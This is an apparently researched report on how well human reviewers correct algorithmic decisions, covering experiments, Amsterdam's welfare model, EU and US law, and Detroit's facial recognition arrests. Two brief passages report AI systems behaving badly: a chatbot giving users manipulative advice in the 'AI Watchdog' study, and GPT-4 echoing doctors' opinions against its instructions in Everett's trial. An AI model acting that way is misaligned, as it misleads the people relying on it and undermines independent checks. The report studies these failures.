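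The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a timed arithmetic test and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

One group of 460 professionals decided without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so participants could have disregarded the marks for gender and nationality.

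Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice affected who got the job or loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

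Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians preferred Italians. These preferences also influenced their choices, about equally in all three groups, so the fair AI neither stopped people from acting on their own biases nor made those biases stronger. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

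The experiment tested discriminatory advice, not target mismatch. The participants also had a reason to accept the bias, because most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They may have been unwilling rather than unable to correct the AI. An employer that wants reviewers to correct a known bias therefore has to make that part of their job, especially if their pay depends on results that the correction would lower.

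### A failed repair in Amsterdam

Repairing a model can fail too. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

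Amsterdam wanted to find incorrect welfare applications, but its model predicted whether a case had been "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted this label was open to subjective interpretation. The model could therefore learn any prejudice in the old labels.

Amsterdam also planned several layers of human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged application is worth investigating, another investigates it, and someone from a different department makes the final decision. The city also promises training and instructions to prevent automation bias. These steps might prevent a wrongful refusal of benefits, but an applicant who had done nothing wrong could still have to hand over bank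 statements or let an investigator into their home before anyone cleared them.

The city first tried the model on earlier applications. Staff investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

A reviewer who read only flagged applications could have got the direction of the bias wrong. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. About 33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were mistaken, compared with 40% of those on Dutch applicants, so the reviewer would have found mistakes more often in Dutch applicants' files. But because the model flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch applicants, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Someone could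 discover this only by also counting the applicants the model had not flagged.

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse for the other cases. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost vanished, so in 2023 the city ran a pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications.

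In the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the city's claim that the model could assess applications better than staff.

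The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be due to chance because the pilot was so small.

Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that developers can't prevent discrimination by adding some optimisation afterwards and need to address its deeper causes. Amsterdam reweighted its old labels but still trained the model to predict them. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace spending with diagnoses and laboratory results, while Amsterdam had its own staff's judgements. Amsterdam's failure is therefore stronger evidence against adjusting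 a model while keeping a doubtful target than against replacing the target.

Returning to human screening did not remove the bias either. The city found in its own analysis that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, much like the model in the pilot.

### What a reviewer would need

Critics of human review have their strongest case on target mismatch. Neither the file nor the later outcome reveals the flaw, and in the one direct comparison, changing the target helped far more than the doctors' decisions did. That comparison comes from a single hospital, but the reasons doctors would miss the problem apply much more widely.

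A reviewer can still correct a mismatch if she knows about it and has independent evidence of what matters. A doctor who knows that the score predicts spending can disregard it when comparing the two women with predicted costs of $10,000, and enrol the one with five illnesses. In the hospital data, ranking everyone by predicted illness reached more illness than the random draw did. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have achieved about 70% of that gain, which gives a rough idea of how much informed reviewers could achieve.

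But that calculation used a computer's predictions for patients across the hospital, while a doctor knows only her own patients. A hospital that had those predictions could use them in place of the spending score. The hospital also did not refer anyone below the 55th percentile to the doctor for consideration, so a sick patient with low enough bills would miss out however well the doctor understood the score.

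Reviewers can also be mistaken about the errors in a score. Some Allegheny hotline workers tried to adjust for a bias against poor families, but judges' overrides in Kentucky were harsher on Black defendants.

The reviewer's evidence must also be free of the problem that distorted the model's target. If the doctor judged need by how often a patient came to the clinic, she would again overlook the woman who can't afford to take time off work. A judge who wants to allow for heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods faces the same difficulty, because much of what she reads about a defendant comes from the police.

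## Which ways of organising review catch more errors?

Many reviewers could spot an error from the information they have but follow the score anyway. An agency may be able to change this by altering the order of the work, how the advice is worded or which cases are chosen. Anything that makes reviewers more sceptical is likely to make them reject more correct scores as well as more wrong ones, so the most useful tests measure both.

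### Judging before seeing the score

Agencies usually show an official the score first and ask them to confirm or change it. In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Agudo and colleagues tested whether people would resist an algorithm's errors better if they had to commit to a judgement first.

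In one experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on two cases and wrong advice on the third. On the third case, 66% of people who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the people who had judged first saw the wrong advice and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the advice from the start. Few people accepted the wrong advice outright, but many moved to "medium". The same researchers ran a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, and wrong advice again removed the benefit of judging first.

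An early judgement therefore helps most if someone keeps it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that an auditor or committee should settle disagreements between the person and the AI, though they did not test this.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several forms of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they use advice, for example by having them wait for it. The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On those questions, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time when they only saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, 27% with cognitive forcing and 49% with no AI.

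Across all questions, though, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that, per 100 questions, forcing added about five right answers on those the AI got wrong and lost about four on those it got right. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such friction better than consumers.

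Asking people to judge first may make them less accurate when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they judged first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they used it from the start. The last two figures did not differ significantly, but doctors who used the AI from the start scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the trial tested doctors' use of good advice more than their ability to catch bad advice.

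Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI copied the doctors' opinions, despite instructions to analyse each case independently first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to hide the doctor's view from the model as well.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checking can become a ritual or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. A small exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is consistent with this. Among 27 participants, those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after accounting for which answer was right.

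### Warnings about errors

A warning is easy to add, but it helps only if it changes what people do with the wrong scores. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments that reused Vicente and Matute's invented tissue samples, with an AI that was again always wrong about one kind. In the first, some of the 175 students were told how often the AI was right or wrong. In the other two, which had 441 online volunteers in total, some people received a general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

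| Experiment | Information given | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

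The general warning worked well in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third while people were using the AI. Across the two experiments, warned participants made errors on about 24% of these samples and unwarned participants on about 32%. Even the warned participants' error rate was far above the 4% for people who had no AI. In the first experiment, "20% wrong" seemed to work better than "80% correct", but the difference could be due to chance. The accuracy information made no noticeable difference on the samples that the AI got right.

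Students who received no information guessed the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, when the true rate was 17%), but they also followed its wrong advice most often. A reviewer can't work out which scores to reject from an overall error rate.

A warning can be more specific if a system can detect when it is needed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that gave manipulative advice. When a second AI flagged the manipulation as it happened, people followed the advice 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% without a flag. A version that also made people write a response had no detectable benefit, though each group had only 30 people. The second AI agreed with the researchers' labels about 80% of the time. An agency that can detect a model's errors this well may do better to correct the scores than to warn reviewers, as a programmer could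 have done with the hotel reviews.

### Advice as a description

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the wording of a biased model's advice could by itself protect people from the bias. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men with mental health emergencies. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. The model recommended the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw only that the model had flagged a risk of violence.

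Participants without advice showed no significant bias. When the biased model gave instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the model gave descriptions instead, neither difference was significant. But the true odds ratio for Black men compared with white men could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1.65, so a moderate bias may have remained.

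Descriptions also weakened the effect of good advice. When an unbiased model recommended calling the police, an instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.7, and a description multiplied them by 1.6. For the other participants, a description had no significant effect. The experiment also had no agreed right answers, so it can't show that people could tell wrong advice from right. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have dismissed the biased model because it recommended the police so often.

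### Records and explanations

Allegheny hotline workers could compare a score with the family's file, which probably helped them make up for false inputs. Every worker had the file, so the county's data can't be used to measure how much it helped. Opening the file takes time, and a worker with a long queue may skip it.

An explanation can save a reviewer time by telling her where to look. If a tool attributes a high score to three earlier reports and links to each one, she can check that in a minute. If it attributes the score to "household instability", she can only decide whether that sounds plausible. A plausible reason may make her less likely to reject a wrong score than if she had been given no reason.

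*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let people verify an answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) finds that explanations reduce overreliance mainly when checking the answer is easier than doing the task.

This helps explain why the results are mixed. Heatmaps that were hard to interpret did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions, and citations persuaded physicians whether or not the advice was right. Yet *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. A reader who checks whether a source supports the claim can catch an error, but one who doesn't open the source may just be reassured that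 it exists. Averaging the effects of such different kinds of explanation, as the 2024 meta-analysis did, can easily give a result near zero.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each to compare ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw either a plain diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

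Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning, compared with 63% to 80% if they saw a list of possible diagnoses. But they followed a wrong diagnosis given without explanation only 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning apparently did not help them reject more errors than no explanation did.

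Some of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

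### Sending only some cases to a person

An agency can also focus review on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the 200 cases it is least certain about contain 60 of those errors. Suppose also that a reviewer overrides 43% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If she reviewed every case, she would fix 43 errors but introduce 90, leaving 47 more than the model made alone. If she reviewed only the 200 uncertain cases, she would fix about 26 errors and introduce 14, leaving about 12 fewer than the model made alone, and she would review a fifth as many cases.

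But nobody would look at the other 40 errors. A model with a systematic flaw can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, as the health score was about patients with low bills, and those cases would never reach the reviewer. The agency needs to send her a random sample of the high-confidence cases too.

In a related arrangement, tested on a large scale in breast screening, a person and an AI read each mammogram separately and only disputed cases go to arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI. This arrangement found about as many cancers with half as many independent human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration.

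The same paper reports an experiment in which a radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Choosing a better threshold might have increased accuracy more than improving the review.

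Arbitration also can't catch an error that both readers make. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, recommends choosing an AI partly for how its errors differ from those of the people it works with.

### What overrides reveal about the model

Correcting one score doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake in the next similar case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many cases and then retrains or redesigns the system. Overrides made in real time can inform systemic oversight, because each one records that somebody who knew the case disagreed with the score.

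The agency first has to keep a record of every case, including those in which the reviewer did not override the model. The record should contain the model's version and inputs, the score shown to the reviewer, her judgement before she saw that score, the final decision and the reason for any change. Staff should add the outcome later. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, also recommends an independent first reading and a record of each disagreement.

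Reviewers' reasons for changing a judgement matter because some changes are not based on the case itself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents who changed their ratings after seeing an AI's output said they had overlooked something in the image, while others said they trusted the AI more than themselves.

Next, an analyst looks for types of case that workers override unusually often. Suppose hotline workers override 8% of scores overall but 25% in the 400 calls where the model was given a count of zero earlier reports. In many of these overrides, the workers note that the file lists several earlier reports. An engineer reruns the database query for all 400 calls and finds that 240 of the zeros are wrong, of which workers had caught 90. Repairing the query corrects the other 150 scores and prevents the same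 error in later calls.

A cluster of overrides can also come from the reviewers' own mistakes, such as some bail judges' reluctance to release defendants without a telephone number. The analyst therefore has to compare outcomes for people with the same score. If defendants without a telephone number do no worse than others, the court should correct the judges rather than the model.

Comparing predictions with outcomes can also reveal that a model serves one group badly when reviewers have missed it. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients an 80% chance of pneumonia. Half of them are over 80, and doctors override ten predictions in each age group. Later tests confirm pneumonia in 80 of the 100 younger patients but only 45 of the 100 older ones. The model greatly overstates the risk for older people, even though the override rates are identical. The hospital could retrain the model, stop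 using it for patients over 80 or withdraw it. A repaired model needs a trial on new cases because good test results may not carry over to practice, as when Amsterdam's reweighted model did well in tests but failed in its pilot.

This method is limited in courts because they don't see what jailed defendants would have done if released. They need a comparison, such as the random assignment of cases to judges. The method is also limited when the model's target is wrong, because the analyst then needs a separate measure of what matters, such as the measure of illness that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

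An analyst can also learn little from the log if reviewers rarely disagree with the algorithm. At RisCanvi's override rate of 3.2%, a group of 200 prisoners would produce about six overrides. Recording reviewers' judgements before they see the score would provide more evidence, because it would preserve disagreements they later abandon, as many people did in the Spanish experiment.

Gaube and colleagues propose a framework but do not test whether it catches more errors. The audit of the health score shows how useful aggregate data can be for finding errors, but it used scores and medical records rather than doctors' overrides.

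### Time pressure and loss of skill

All these arrangements depend on reviewers having time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first added 57 seconds per case, or 92 seconds when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions. That is about one and a half to two and a half hours per 100 cases. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* cites a 2026 review in which up to 30% of physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong AI advice under time pressure. It also says that clinicians required to use scores begin to click through warnings within a month. These second-hand claims in a debate article are weak evidence, but they describe a risk that short experiments with attentive volunteers would miss.

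Reviewers may also become worse at catching errors the longer they use a model. In the colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, the share of patients in whom doctors found growths without AI fell by six percentage points. If AI caused the whole drop, those doctors would miss growths in about 60 more patients per 1,000 when working without it.

A hospital could track this by switching the AI off for a random sample of patients, which would also give doctors practice. But those patients would lose the AI's help. In the colonoscopy trial, AI raised detection by about 14 percentage points, so without it doctors would miss growths in about 70 more of every 500 patients. Where a second look takes little extra time, as with mammograms, doctors could practise by reading each image alone before the AI checks it. Everett and colleagues' sessions lasted only an hour, so they can't show whether this would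 preserve doctors' skill over several years.

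## Should the law accept human review as a safeguard for a weak model?

Few laws require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors. The legal outcome often depends on whether a person takes part in the decision at all. If software refuses a loan by itself, for example, European law gives the applicant protections that she may lose when a bank employee makes the final decision. Courts and legislators therefore need a way to tell when an employee's part in the decision is large enough to count.

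### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

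The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a bank could have a clerk approve every refusal with a click and then say that a person had decided. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and Green quotes their guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which facts it used or how it weighted them. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

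The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave applicants unable to get an explanation of their score. SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated it, would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not explain it. The judges left the German court to determine whether national law contained a valid exception.

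The ruling makes the clerk's click much less useful, because the test is how far the final decision depends on the score. But the judges did not say how much reliance is too much. Their reasoning also concerned a score that one company sells to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that runs its own model.

Measuring reliance by counting overrides could do harm when the model is good. Green notes that some official guidance would treat decisions as solely automated if staff agreed with the algorithm too often. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a regulator expects staff to override at least 100. A reviewer who corrected all 50 errors would still have to change 50 right answers to wrong ones to reach 100, which would leave accuracy at 95%.

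Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), would drop the rule that automated decisions are prohibited with limited exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a compromise text from April 2026 would keep the prohibition. But it would make the exception for contracts easier to use, since a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EU governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current Article 22 applies until the governments and Parliament agree on a final text.

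### Scores that inform a sentence

American courts have cited judges' discretion as a reason to accept risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a COMPAS score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and required each score to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling still stands in Wisconsin.

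Green argues that this reasoning contradicts itself. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in showing it to the judge if it may never change one. A defender could reply that a score may tip a close case as one factor among several. But the court approved this sentence on the ground that the score had made no difference, which gives little guidance for cases where it does.

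The required list of concerns has a similar weakness. It warns the judge that COMPAS scores may be wrong or biased but doesn't identify which scores are. In experiments, such general warnings only sometimes helped people reject wrong advice.

### Rules about what reviewers must do

Newer laws set requirements for the review itself. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. According to Gaube and colleagues, this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary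 competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require anyone to count how many errors the overseers catch. A hospital could train its radiologists, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority to reject a suggestion. It could then argue that it had complied, even if they accepted most of the wrong suggestions, as happened in the mammogram experiment. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly ambitious levels of oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy. Legislators could have said which level they expected.

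Article 14 also has no practical force yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May to delay the rules for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect in July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

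The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's general ban on automated decisions, replacing Article 22 in British law with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far it relied on profiling.

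California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Its regulations cover businesses that make significant decisions about, for example, jobs, housing and health care. These businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. A reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must generally notify people and let them opt out, though in some cases it can offer an appeal to a person instead of an opt-out. The regulations do not cover public agencies, such as courts or child-protection hotlines.

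California's test can exclude sham review, such as a clerk clicking through refusals, but it can't identify reviewers who make things worse. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would probably have passed it, since they had other information and full authority, yet an estimated 90% of them did worse than the tool.

### Green's argument

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk tools, including *Loomis*. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

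Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. Limits on solely automated decisions rarely affect the most disputed public tools, because an official already makes the final decision. Officials with discretion can reject bad output, but they often misjudge which output is bad. Police in London, for example, believed facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they actually were.

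Documents that call for "meaningful" human input suggest reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the other evidence. Green replies that most officials in high-stakes settings already have that freedom. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

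If review doesn't work, requiring it can do harm. A promise of review makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, managers and suppliers can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Austria's public employment service, for instance, had an algorithm for assessing job seekers, which it promoted as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

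The evidence for this last step is the weakest part of the argument. Green gives examples but does not measure how many agencies would have rejected a tool if they could not have promised review. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too broad. Allegheny hotline workers made up for many false inputs, and people improved on the AI in many experiments where they were better at the task than the AI. But the policies in the survey apply whether or not the reviewers can do the job.

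Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, but does not want to ban all algorithms or remove people from decisions. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited however accurate the technology became. For other uses, the agency would consider how far it can trust the algorithm, given the stakes, and how much individual judgement the decision needs.

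| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only as far as research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, using the algorithm only as far as research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would also have to test the combination. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and don't affect anyone's case, and then testing the staff who would use the tool. The agency would publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. Departments there report to the city council, which discusses each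 proposal in public and votes on it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used the tool.

### Facial recognition in Detroit

In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to someone who had stolen watches from a shop. Officers were supposed to investigate the match before acting on it. Green reports that the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and that the police chief later said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

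The investigation was clearly poor, but the chief and the suppliers had decided to use a system that was, by the chief's own estimate, wrong 96% of the time. Suppose that 96 of 100 leads point to innocent people, and that officers clear 90% of those people without clearing anyone guilty. Even after such an impressive check, about ten innocent people would remain suspects, along with only four guilty ones.

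A second check also adds little if it repeats the first one's mistake. Police often put a suspect's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness to pick out the criminal. The digital rights group EFF points out that facial recognition finds people who look like the criminal. If the software picks an innocent man because of that resemblance, the witness is likely to pick him too.

After arresting Williams, the department required three independent sign-offs before officers could use facial recognition in an investigation, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The department also said a match could only be a tip. These rules added reviewers, but they did not end wrongful arrests, according to Metro Times. In one case, a woman eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking, and the department announced further changes in August 2023, Fortune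 (2024) reports.

Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement also bars police from arresting someone based solely on a match or on a line-up that directly follows one, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. Police need independent and reliable evidence that links a person to the crime before they hold a line-up. The city must also train officers in the technology's risks and audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

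Requiring independent evidence is the most useful of these rules. Three supervisors looking at the same two photographs can all make the same mistake, but a phone record or fingerprint does not depend on what the suspect looks like. The audit could also uncover errors that nobody has complained about. Green and the ACLU would still prefer a ban, partly because facial recognition can expand police surveillance even when every match is correct.

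### What review can offer besides accuracy

A person who loses her benefits or her liberty may want someone to hear her side even if the decision stays the same. Green accepts much of this. He cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and he agrees that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgement. Dignity is a good reason to involve a human reviewer, whether or not the reviewer predicts better than a model.

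Concern for dignity is not a reason to use a weak score, though, because an agency can give someone a hearing without any model. And a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a file and never speaks to the person it describes shows little respect for that person's dignity.

Appeals are more promising than routine checking because they bring in new information. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because its records include a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. An employee who reads only the file has no reason to doubt the record, but the applicant can recognise the mistake at once and prove it, so the bank can correct it.

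But many people don't appeal. Green points out that they may lack the knowledge or money to do so, and that the harm has already begun by the time they complain. If only 50 of 1,000 wrongly refused applicants appealed, even a perfect appeals process would leave 950 errors uncorrected. An applicant is also unlikely to discover from her own case that a model treats people like her unfairly.

Review can also make someone answerable for a decision. A court can question an official about her reasons, whereas a score can be explained only by its formula. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Green would still hold front-line staff responsible if they could reasonably have been expected to do the job, and he would hold managers responsible for choosing the tool.

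### What counts as a weak model

If a legislature bans a weak model, officials may make worse decisions without it, as the two randomised trials in child protection suggest. Green answers that an agency without an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways, which is true, but those reforms also need evidence that they work.

A ban would also need a definition of "weak", and accuracy alone is a poor measure. If 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime before trial, a model that labels nobody dangerous is right 95% of the time but useless, because it identifies none of them. The AUC avoids that problem but cannot reveal a badly placed threshold or a mistaken target like the health score's.

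A more sensible standard is to compare the harm from errors with and without the model, for each group it affects. Someone still has to decide how bad each error is. That is a political choice, which is one reason Green insists on public approval.

### Relying on review only where it works

While the AI Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) proposed a different remedy in *Human Oversight Done Right*. Before anyone used a high-risk system, a test would compare the results of decisions made under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. If human oversight did not prevent harm, the law should not rely on it and might even limit or prohibit human involvement. Walter also suggested giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions. In an online experiment he cites, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average,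 while feedback improved both.

Green explicitly rejects abandoning human oversight, although Walter attributes that position to Green. They disagree instead about what should happen after a failed test. In the invented hotline example, staff make 200 errors in 1,000 calls when they work alone, the model makes 150, and staff who see the model's score make 170.

Staff with training and authority would satisfy most existing rules, so the county would keep making 170 errors. Review fails Walter's test because it adds 20 errors to the model's 150. If the county then removed the staff from the decision, it would make 150 errors. The tool also fails on a strict reading of Green's proposal, which requires the agency to show both that the tool improves decisions and that people can perform the oversight expected of them. The county would then go back to making 200 errors until it found something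 better.

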